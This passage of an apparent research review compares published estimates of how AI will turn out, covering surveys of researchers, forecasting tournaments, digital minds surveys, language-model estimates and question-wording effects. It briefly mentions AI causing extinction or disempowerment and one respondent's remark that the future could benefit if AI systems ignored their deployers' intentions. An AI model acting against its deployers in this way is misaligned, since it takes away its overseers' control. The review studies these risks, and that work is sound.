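The five-way question and the general version have the same median, but the mean is 7 percentage points higher in the general version. Chance can't explain this difference, because the general version's mean of 16.2% has a standard error of only about 0.6 points. The lower half of answers to each question falls between 0% and 5%, so most of the difference must come from the more worried half, who gave much higher numbers in the general version.

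The question format may be part of the reason. In the five-way question, a respondent who raises the probability of "extremely bad" has to lower the probability of another listed category, while the direct question lists no alternatives. Stated probabilities often shift with the number and grouping of the answer categories, an effect known as partition dependence.

Respondents may also have had different outcomes in mind. Only the direct question mentions disempowerment. Someone who imagines humans living comfortably under the control of machines might count this as disempowerment when answering the direct question, but as "on balance bad" or even "neutral" in the five-way question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies to common criticisms of the surveys and acknowledges that it isn't clear what sort of extremely bad outcomes researchers imagine. Some respondents wrote comments about risks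 other than extinction.

The five-way question also concerns the effects of HLMI, whereas the direct question covers any future AI advances, including a weaker system that helps terrorists make a virus. This broader scope could raise the answers to the direct question. But the direct question doesn't tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which could lower them. The direct question also came at the end of the survey, after many respondents had spent time on questions about the dangers of AI. Because the two questions differ in all these ways, the results can't show how much each difference affected the answers.

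Grace and colleagues consider the answers to the two kinds of question close. They suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or a similar loss of power. The medians fit this reading, but the means don't. Anyone who thinks permanent disempowerment is extremely bad should consider an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as extinction or disempowerment, unless they expect AI weaker than HLMI to be the cause.

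The median for the loss-of-control version was twice the median for the general version. It should have been no higher, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Naming a specific cause may make a disaster easier to imagine, but the two medians were the same in 2022, when far fewer people answered.

Grace and colleagues report no direct question about extremely good outcomes, so the 23% mean has never been checked against one. If asking directly nearly doubles the mean for extremely bad outcomes, it might also raise the mean for extremely good ones. A comparison of the two should at least use figures from the same question. On the five-way question, the mean for extremely good outcomes is about 2.6 times the mean for extremely bad ones. Comparing the same 23% with the 16.2% from the direct question would reduce that ratio to 1.4, even though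 the researchers were no less hopeful.

### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

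The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median can jump when only a few people change their minds. If most people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, it moves from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of respondents answer at least 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents to this question did so, and in 2024, 51% did across all three versions of the question. The mean is therefore a better guide to how much more worried researchers became.

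Portfolio gives no results for the five-way question, so we can't tell whether respondents lowered their probability of an extremely good outcome as they raised their probability of the worst one. They may not have, since they could have taken the extra probability from the middle categories.

The answers were also about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Researchers had already moved their date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier again, from 2047 to 2042.

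### Did the people who replied differ from the rest?

In 2023, 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not take part in its survey. The results would exaggerate the risk if people who worry about AI were more willing to answer, or the chance of a good outcome if enthusiasts were. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

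Self-selected samples can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event, the mean answer to an adapted version of the general extinction question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The wording and answer format were slightly different, and the survey took place more than two years later, but much of the difference probably reflects who chose to attend.

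AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by writing to every author it could reach at six leading publication venues. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. It sent reminders and offered participants $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. In the *FAQ*, Grace argues that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested that the rate would be only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people.

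Some critics suspected that unconcerned researchers quit the survey when they reached the questions about extinction. But 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Grace shows that the median would still be 5% even if the people who quit or skipped the direct question were the least worried.

That calculation can't be extended to people who never started the survey, because if all of them had answered 0%, the median for all the invited researchers would be 0%. AI Impacts has to rely on indirect evidence about this group. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought had the same median as everyone else, 5%.

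This makes it unlikely that a small group of worried people produced the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about hopes, because the replies in the *FAQ* are mostly about risk. The *FAQ* also reports that women were about a third less likely to respond than average, and that those who did respond expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. If more women had responded, both figures might have been slightly lower, but only about one in ten of the researchers invited were women.

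Survey results also depend on who is invited. AI Impacts believes its 2024 sample included too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues it recruited from. Researchers at these companies could be more hopeful or more fearful than other researchers.

### Is this a question for AI researchers?

AI researchers know a lot about how AI works and what it may soon be able to do. But whether HLMI would be good for humanity also depends on who controls it, how governments react and how people share the wealth, and AI researchers have no special training in these matters. They also aren't expert forecasters, and Grace and colleagues point out that specialists have often done poorly at predicting events in their own fields.

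The researchers' answers about timing are a reason to doubt their answers about outcomes. In 2023, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two dates should be about the same, because an occupation consists of tasks. If a change of wording can shift a forecast by 69 years, it could also shift a forecast of how good the future will be.

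Grace agrees that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She gives two reasons for asking for them anyway. First, the surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, which people used to deny. Second, governments have to guess about the future when they decide whether to speed up or regulate a technology, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know the subject.

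The first defence is about what researchers believe, so it works whether or not their forecasts are accurate. By the same reasoning, the surveys show that many researchers take the possibility of an extremely good future seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that its chance is anywhere near 10% or 23%.

### Shares of people are not probabilities

Other polls report how many people expect AI to be good overall and how many expect it to be bad. The best known may be a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. According to Portfolio, 56% of the AI experts in the survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults.

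The 56% is the share of experts who expect a positive effect, not the chance they give it. Suppose everyone who thinks a positive effect is more likely than not says that they expect one. If 56 out of 100 experts put the chance at 60% and the other 44 put it at 40%, the poll result will be 56%, but the average probability will be about 51%. If 17 out of 100 members of the public put the chance at 95% and the other 83 put it at 45%, the poll result will be only 17%, but the average probability will be about 54%, higher than the experts'. These numbers are invented, and the public may well be more pessimistic than the experts, but the shares alone can't show by how much.

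In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, while the average probability of a good outcome was 52%. Pew's question was about one country over two decades and set a lower bar than "extremely good", so its results are weak evidence about the chance of a flourishing future in the long run.

The share of optimists varies from poll to poll. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors in which 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. In that poll, 48.5% expected the long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. The difference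 between the two polls is poor evidence that experts have become less optimistic since 2023, because the professors and the researchers answered different questions, and even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

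## What have forecasters and other specialists estimated?

Forecasters and specialists have mostly estimated how likely AI is to do severe harm, and few have given a probability for a very good outcome. Their estimates of harm still help in estimating the chance of flourishing, because some of these people also described what they expect if the worst doesn't happen. One survey included a question about whether digital minds will have good lives.

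### Sceptics and worried experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. According to *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), an article by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about how AI would develop in the short term.

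In April and May 2023, the institute followed this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

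The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the start, the median sceptic gave this a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain much of the gap between them.

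These medians don't represent experts or superforecasters in general, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. The average of the two medians, about 10%, means little, since it depends on the decision to recruit equal numbers from each side. Estimates also varied within each group. One concerned participant gave a 60% chance of catastrophe, while one sceptic gave one in a billion.

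The project defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Bostrom did, as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship run by AI would not count if it kept billions of people alive and the economy growing. The organisers also asked about a less extreme disaster, in which AI kills at least 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 32%.

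Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the gap to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and many thought it would be hard to kill every human. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

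In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader suggests that the concerned participants had to explain why a break with history would happen, while sceptics could simply point out that nothing like it had happened before. Another reader replies that long, complex arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably too weak to justify such a high estimate.

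However, people who forecast AI progress well don't always give low estimates of risk. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed predictions from a group it sums up as "junior AI professionals". Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while only 38% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave such outcomes at least 10%. This makes it harder to dismiss worried forecasters as people who misjudge AI progress, though accurate predictions about the next year don't show that someone is right about the long run.

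### Would rapid growth be a good sign?

The sceptics' belief in slow change is a reason to doubt a sudden utopia as well as sudden extinction. Their median forecast was a 2% chance of "transformative" economic growth, meaning that at some point by 2070 the world economy is at least 15% larger than in any earlier year. The median among concerned participants was 43%. The highest forecast from a sceptic was 11.2%, below the lowest from a concerned participant, which was 15%.

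Such growth could end poverty, but only eight of the 22 participants said it would lower their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. Ten said it would raise their estimate, and four said it would make no difference.

One concerned participant put the risk at 60% with transformative growth and about 14% without it, because they thought AI capable of transforming the economy would have much in common with AI capable of destroying the world. Another put the risk at 1% with such growth and about 20% without it. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so this participant reasoned that growth on that scale would show people had learned to control very powerful systems.

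Economic growth from AI could therefore be evidence for or against a good future, depending on whether it is stronger evidence of how powerful AI has become or of how well people can control it.

### The next thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of harms over a longer period. The harms were humans going extinct, the human population falling by at least half, and the average life rating falling below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least one of these in each period.

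| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these harms by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group put the chance of severe harm at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because, as in the AI Impacts survey, each figure is a separate median.

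The wider definition of harm accounts for much of the change. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptics' median. For the wider set of harms by 2100, it was less than five times the sceptics' median, although the gap grew from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period beyond 2100 brought the two groups' totals close together, because the sceptics expected most of the danger to come after that date.

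The two groups' totals are similar, but they worry about different outcomes. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction before 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being, compared with the concerned group's 2%. Extinction would permanently rule out human flourishing, whereas people might recover from a century of low well-being and flourish later, so a thousand-year estimate of severe harm can't simply replace the risk of catastrophe in the chain rule.

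### What the other 60% or 70% includes

The last row of the table is the chance that AI causes none of the listed harms, which is different from the chance that it turns out well. The global average life rating in 2025 was 5.44, so people's lives could become clearly worse without the average falling below 4. The row also includes permanent dictatorships, worlds ruined by something other than AI, and worlds where nobody ever builds advanced AI. The suffering of animals or digital minds does not affect the row's value.

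The organisers also asked participants for the probabilities of scenarios in which people develop powerful AI by 2100 and human well-being is high. "Powerful" here means better than humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of the economy's fields. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the two groups' median probabilities were of the same order of magnitude.

The other answers show roughly how much probability was left for good outcomes. The concerned group gave 35% to the listed harms by 2100, 12% to a world where nobody develops powerful AI, and 4% to one where people develop it but don't use it widely, which leaves about 49%. The sceptics gave these outcomes 7.6%, 10% and 20.4%, which leaves 62%. These figures are better read as rough upper limits on the chance that AI makes life very good by 2100, because separate medians don't add up exactly and some of the remaining outcomes may be mediocre.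 Even so, they suggest that the groups disagreed far less about good outcomes than about existential catastrophe.

The sceptics' explanations show that someone can think catastrophe unlikely without expecting AI to lead to flourishing. Some expected AI to remain a tool, with effects like those of the internet. Others thought AI systems would act more independently but stay under control or share human values, with largely positive results. Some expected humans and AI to merge gradually. Others thought AI might cause civilisation to collapse but that humanity would later recover. Many thought people might develop powerful AI but hardly use it, perhaps because of the cost. Of these outcomes, only the one in which more independent AI systems stay under control or share human values is clearly good. If AI changed life only about as much as the internet did, the result would be far from utopia.

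Participants also said when they expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some participants, like supporters of a worthy successor, said this would not necessarily be bad.

All these forecasts date from the spring of 2023, and the participants might give different answers now, after more than three years of AI progress.

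### How many digital minds, and how soon?

The estimates above concern humans. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about digital minds in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). Most were researchers in digital minds, AI or philosophy, and seven were professional forecasters. The survey covered only digital minds whose capacity to be benefited or harmed ("welfare capacity") is at least roughly that of a typical human.

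The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will ever create them. The median estimates for when this happens were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The obstacle respondents mentioned most often was a catastrophe happening first. The chain rule requires estimates that assume humanity avoids catastrophe, and theirs would therefore have been higher under that assumption.

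The median estimate for 2040 was about 50% among both digital minds researchers and AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. They also cite a larger survey in which both AI researchers and the US public gave a 50% chance of AI systems with subjective experience by 2050, so skewed recruitment may not explain the estimated timing.

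For questions about what happens next, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind is a machine learning system created by 2040. Their median estimates of how long it would take for all digital minds together to reach a given welfare capacity were:

| Combined welfare capacity equal to | Years after the first digital mind |
|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 |
| 1 million humans | 2 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 |
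| 1 trillion humans | 10 |

Respondents expected such fast growth partly because an organisation that can run one digital mind would probably have enough computing power to run many copies. Others thought that regulation, energy shortages or a lack of demand would slow it. A few expected growth to take hundreds or thousands of years, or said that digital minds would never reach some of these levels.

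If the medians are right, about 8 billion humans would account for less than 1% of the combined welfare capacity of humans and digital minds ten years after the first digital mind appears. On the total view, the quality of digital lives could then matter far more than that of human lives. But some respondents doubted that we can compare or add up the welfare of such different beings.

### Will digital minds have good lives?

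Caviola and Saad asked respondents to rate the combined welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one appears, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The 52 people who answered leaned slightly positive, with a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4. Their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 20% expected the combined welfare to be negative.

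As in the Pew poll, that 20% is a share of people, not a probability. The question was about welfare "in expectation", meaning averaged over the ways things could go. One respondent might choose 5 because they are sure digital minds will have mildly pleasant lives. Another might choose 5 because they see a 75% chance of wonderful lives and a 25% chance of terrible ones. Their answers are the same, although the second person sees a substantial risk of vast suffering.

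Hopeful respondents pointed out that people could design digital minds to be happy, and that companies might want to because happier systems could be more productive or easier to sell. Digital minds might also be able to change themselves to avoid bad experiences. Worried respondents thought people would treat digital minds as tools, give them no legal protection and assign them tedious work. They also thought training could involve intense suffering if it relies on punishment.

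Respondents also expected the public to significantly underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare. This supports those who are worried, because people are less likely to protect beings that they don't think can suffer. But designers could make digital minds happy for commercial reasons even if the public didn't care about their welfare.

The question also covers only ten years. Early mistreatment might end once laws protect digital minds, as child labour did in many countries, or it might become permanent if the economy came to depend on it. The ratings are therefore evidence about how the first generation of digital minds might fare, but only weak evidence about the long-term future of sentient life.

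### Losing most of the future's value

In May 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term risks from AI. Both concerned the chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", the first because of too little technical research on AI safety and the second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 people who replied gave a median of 20% for the first and 30% for the second. The means were about 10 percentage points higher.

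This bar is much closer to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's idea of existential catastrophe than to extinction, because a future can lose most of its potential value while everyone in it lives well. Some respondents found this confusing. One pointed out that the phrase could describe either a destroyed world or a future that is far better than the present but still falls far short of what was possible. This person gave 20% as a compromise and would have gone higher or lower if the question had specified one meaning. Another worried about a drug that makes everyone happy and leaves humanity content to live like monks.

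These differences in interpretation may explain part of the spread in estimates, which ran from about 2% to 98%. The survey can't show how much, because people who imagined the same future could also have disagreed about how likely it was.

A median of 30% for AI that fails to follow its deployers' intentions does not imply a 70% chance of flourishing either, because the question excluded other ways the future could go badly. It left out losses that have nothing to do with AI, as well as those caused by AI that does what its deployers want. For example, a dictator with obedient AI could destroy most of the future's value. One respondent noted that the future could benefit if AI systems ignored what their deployers wanted.

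People who chose to reply may have been more worried than those who didn't. The researcher who ran the survey predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a similar claim about failed safety research more than a 10% chance of being true, but only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did.

A reader who kept a database of published estimates still found the results surprisingly high. They ranked about fourth out of roughly 15, though most of the others used different definitions or time spans. Another commenter found it plausible that people give lower figures in public to avoid seeming strange, and recalled doing this unintentionally in conversation. If so, named individuals' public estimates may understate how worried they are. The same pressure could affect estimates of good outcomes, since confidently predicting utopia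 can sound just as strange.

### Asking language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Kauk repeated the question five times for each model and setting and averaged the answers.

The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023 gave between 0% and 70%. The researchers' median was lower than the models', at 5%, but their mean was higher (16.2% compared with 10.2%) because some researchers gave very high estimates.

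The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. They learn from overlapping collections of text, which may include the published results of the survey Kauk used, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

Some of the variation is harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This may be because more capable models understand the danger better, or because developers train them on different text or adjust their answers differently. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older models did, but did not give higher estimates.

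Kauk did not ask the models about good outcomes, so the study contains no estimates of the chance of flourishing. Asking the same models the five-way question would take little effort, but their answers would probably be even harder to interpret, because people have published far fewer estimates of flourishing for the models to learn from.

### Which figures can be compared?

Two estimates are directly comparable only if they use the same threshold, count the same beings and cover the same period. Kauk's figure is directly comparable to the AI researchers' answers to the same question. The estimates from the tournament and the adversarial collaboration are nearly comparable, since both cover the period up to 2100, but the collaboration counted permanent collapse as well as extinction.

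The concerned group's 20% and the 2021 survey's median of 30% are estimates for different outcomes, so someone could consistently give both. The 20% covers only extinction and collapse by 2100, while the 30% has no time limit and could include a happy world that falls far short of its potential.

| Source | Bar | Beings counted | Horizon | Estimate | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, from 80,000 Hours | Extinction caused by AI | Humans | By 2100 | 3% (experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) | The collaboration's figures for 2100, roughly |
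| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction or permanent collapse caused by AI | Humans | By 2100 | 20% (concerned), 0.12% (sceptics) | The tournament's figures, roughly |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction, loss of half the population or very low life ratings caused by AI | Humans | By 3023 | 40% (concerned), 30% (sceptics) | No other row |
| 2021 survey of people working on AI risk | Far less value than possible because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | Not stated | No limit | Median 30% | No other row |
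| Caviola and Saad | Balance of good and bad experiences | Digital minds | Ten years after the first | Median 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 | No other row, as it is not a probability |
| Kauk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Humans | No limit | Median 10% (language models) | Researchers' answers to the same question in 2023 (median 5%) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extremely good effects of HLMI | Humans | Long run | Median 10%, mean 23% | Extremely bad effects in the same question (median 5%, mean 9%) |

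## How do wording and answer format change the estimates?

A question's wording and answer format can change an estimate even when the outcome, the beings counted and the period stay the same. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 fell by a factor of 750,000. Such effects can distort comparisons between the chance of flourishing and the risk of catastrophe, because the two figures often come from questions in different formats.

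### The pull of an even spread

Probability estimates can depend on how a question's wording divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. For example, someone who knows nothing about next week's weather might be asked how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day. They might think of two possibilities, that it will be or it won't, and answer 50%. If they were asked how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they might think of seven possibilities and answer 14%, even though the event is the same.

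Fox and Rottenstreich tested pairs of questions like these in 2003. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, reviewed the results and repeated most of the experiments. In one original study, people gave exactly the even share (such as one in seven) in 49% of answers with the second kind of wording, compared with 19% with the first. The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. In another study, participants read part of a letter recommending a job candidate and estimated the candidate's chance of success. Their median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested only success or failure, and 23% when it drew attention to the whole set of possible outcomes.

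Those groups had only 32 and 41 people. Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans and again found the effect in most of the scenarios, including the one about the job candidate, though it was weaker. They found no consistent effect for one of the original questions or for a study in which people chose between bets.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) point out that decision analysts have considerable freedom in how they divide up the possibilities. They suggest that people typically start by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. This bias toward equal probabilities is stronger when people know less, according to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which presents a model of how people judge probabilities. Estimates of flourishing may be especially prone to it, since nobody has seen a civilisation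 with advanced AI.

We can work out what this does to an estimate with a simple model of the kind that *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes, in which an answer is a mixture of a person's belief and an even spread. Suppose the mixture is 70% belief and 30% even spread:

stated probability = 0.7 × belief + 0.3 × (number of good categories ÷ number of all categories)

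Suppose Ana believes there is a 60% chance of a good outcome, but her survey answers give that belief only 70% of the weight and give the other 30% to an even spread across the answer categories. In a survey where one of four categories is good, the even spread gives good outcomes 25%, so her answer is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 25% = 49.5%. In a survey where three of six categories are good, the even spread gives good outcomes 50%, so her answer is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%. She would appear to think a good outcome more likely than not only in the second survey.

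A researcher can reverse this arithmetic to recover the belief from the answers. If randomly chosen halves of a sample each answer one version, and their means are 49.5% and 57%, the gap is 7.5 points. The even shares differ by 25 points, so the weight on the even spread is 7.5 ÷ 25 = 30%. Subtracting the even spread's contribution from the first mean leaves 42%, and dividing by 0.7 recovers the belief of 60%. This works only if the weight is the same in both versions.

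The 30% figure is invented and probably too high for many respondents. A 30% pull towards an even split between yes and no would have kept every answer at 15% or above, but at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less to AI Impacts' direct question about extinction.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 members of the public alongside its 2022 tournament. Williams notes in a post written with the institute that they were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. They answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

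In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities written as odds, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Median estimate by 2100 | In percentages | In odds | Ratio |
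|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

One explanation is that people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely writes 1% or 2%. They see odds used for lotteries and freak accidents, where the numbers are huge. The examples may also have caused the change, because several were very rare events. The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. One forum reader suggested a better test, in which one group would see the lightning and presidency examples as percentages and another would see odds for ordinary events, such as 1 in 6 for a die.

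An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for the tournament's participants, because the experts already had views on the subject and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. Another reader replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. If asking for odds lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 instead of 600,000, their 3% estimate for extinction caused by AI would become about 1 in 300,000. The follow-up involved only the public, so it didn't test the size of the effect among experts or superforecasters.

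It also doesn't show that answers given as odds are closer to what people believe. An answer of 1 in 30 million makes extinction from AI a hundred times less likely than death by lightning, while 2% makes it 6,000 times more likely. Many people would probably hesitate over both comparisons if they saw them side by side. Asking only for percentages doesn't produce stable answers from the public either. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that US respondents' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

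Nobody seems to have run the odds experiment on good outcomes. The format may matter little for someone who gives flourishing a 40% chance, since 40% and "2 in 5" are both familiar. It could matter a lot for near-best futures, where a forecaster who means "almost impossible" might write 1%. The definition of a best feasible future requires a judgement about the top 1 in 10,000 of possible outcomes, which is hard for anyone who thinks in whole percentages.

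### Vague labels

In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) tested how well readers' interpretations matched a standard scheme that assigns numerical ranges to phrases such as "unlikely". The interpretations matched the scheme better on all three measures when readers saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Seeing numbers also helped readers tell low probabilities from high ones.

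An estimate isn't useful if the outcome is vague. One forum user wanted to take a survey about the future of AI and animals but couldn't answer it. Depending on the definition, they could see "post-AGI" (after the arrival of artificial general intelligence) as already here or as something that would never come. They also had no idea whether a shrimp's suffering matters almost as much as a person's or a trillion times less. Their answers could have ranged from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They suggested making each question clear enough for a forecasting website to publish. A researcher who expected to lead later surveys agreed that the questions needed the right amount of detail, but said that more detail might make them less accessible.

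This trade-off is worse for flourishing than for extinction, because a survey can describe extinction in one line, while even a short account of common-sense utopia covers freedom, war, animals and digital minds.

### Estimates that depend on an assumption

The answer to a conditional question can depend heavily on what people are told to assume. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks under two assumptions. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address those risks.

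For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons, the experts gave a mean probability of 21.5% to catastrophic harm within five years under business as usual, and 12% with mitigations. For competition between AI developers or states, the mean fell from 16.6% to about 7%. Assuming mitigations roughly halved these estimates, even though the same people answered both versions.

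Each figure assumes a particular scenario for what governments will do. To give an overall probability, the experts would need to weight each scenario by how likely they think it is. An expert who agreed with both means for dangerous capabilities and thought the two scenarios equally likely would arrive at 0.5 × 21.5% + 0.5 × 12% ≈ 17%. This calculation works only if the scenarios cover every possibility, and a worldwide ban on the most powerful systems fits neither. The experts may also have imagined different policies, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations short.

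The chance of flourishing should also be averaged across scenarios, weighted by how likely each one is. If Ana gives it 50% assuming nobody regulates AI and 70% assuming governments do, and thinks regulation has a 60% chance, her overall estimate is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 70% = 62%. Her 70% shouldn't be set against a risk of catastrophe that assumes no regulation, because the two estimates describe different scenarios.

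### Seven bins at a Harvard lecture

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how several of these choices can affect estimates at once. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by the president of MIRI, who argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. A moderated conversation with counterarguments followed, and then audience questions. The speaker and the moderator surveyed the audience before and after the event, and matched both sets of answers for 89 people.

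They took AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment and asked respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They also replaced the free answer with seven bins: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. To calculate averages, they treated each answer as the midpoint of its bin.

The Harvard survey's bins alone would change the AI researchers' results. The median researcher in 2023 answered 5%, which would have fallen in the 5–20% bin and counted as 12.5%, its midpoint. An answer of one in a million would have counted as 2.5%, the same as an answer of 4%. The bins also had labels, and the 20–40% bin was labeled "possible but unlikely". Someone who would describe a 3% chance in those words could have chosen that bin and counted as 30%, ten times too high.

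Answer bins also distort changes over time. A move from 59% to 61% during the evening would count as a 20-point rise, from a midpoint of 50% to one of 70%, but a move from 41% to 59% would not register. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though the bins make the size of the shift uncertain. Its direction is clear, since 29 of the 35 people who changed bins moved up and 6 moved down. The shift was largest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom moved up and none down. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

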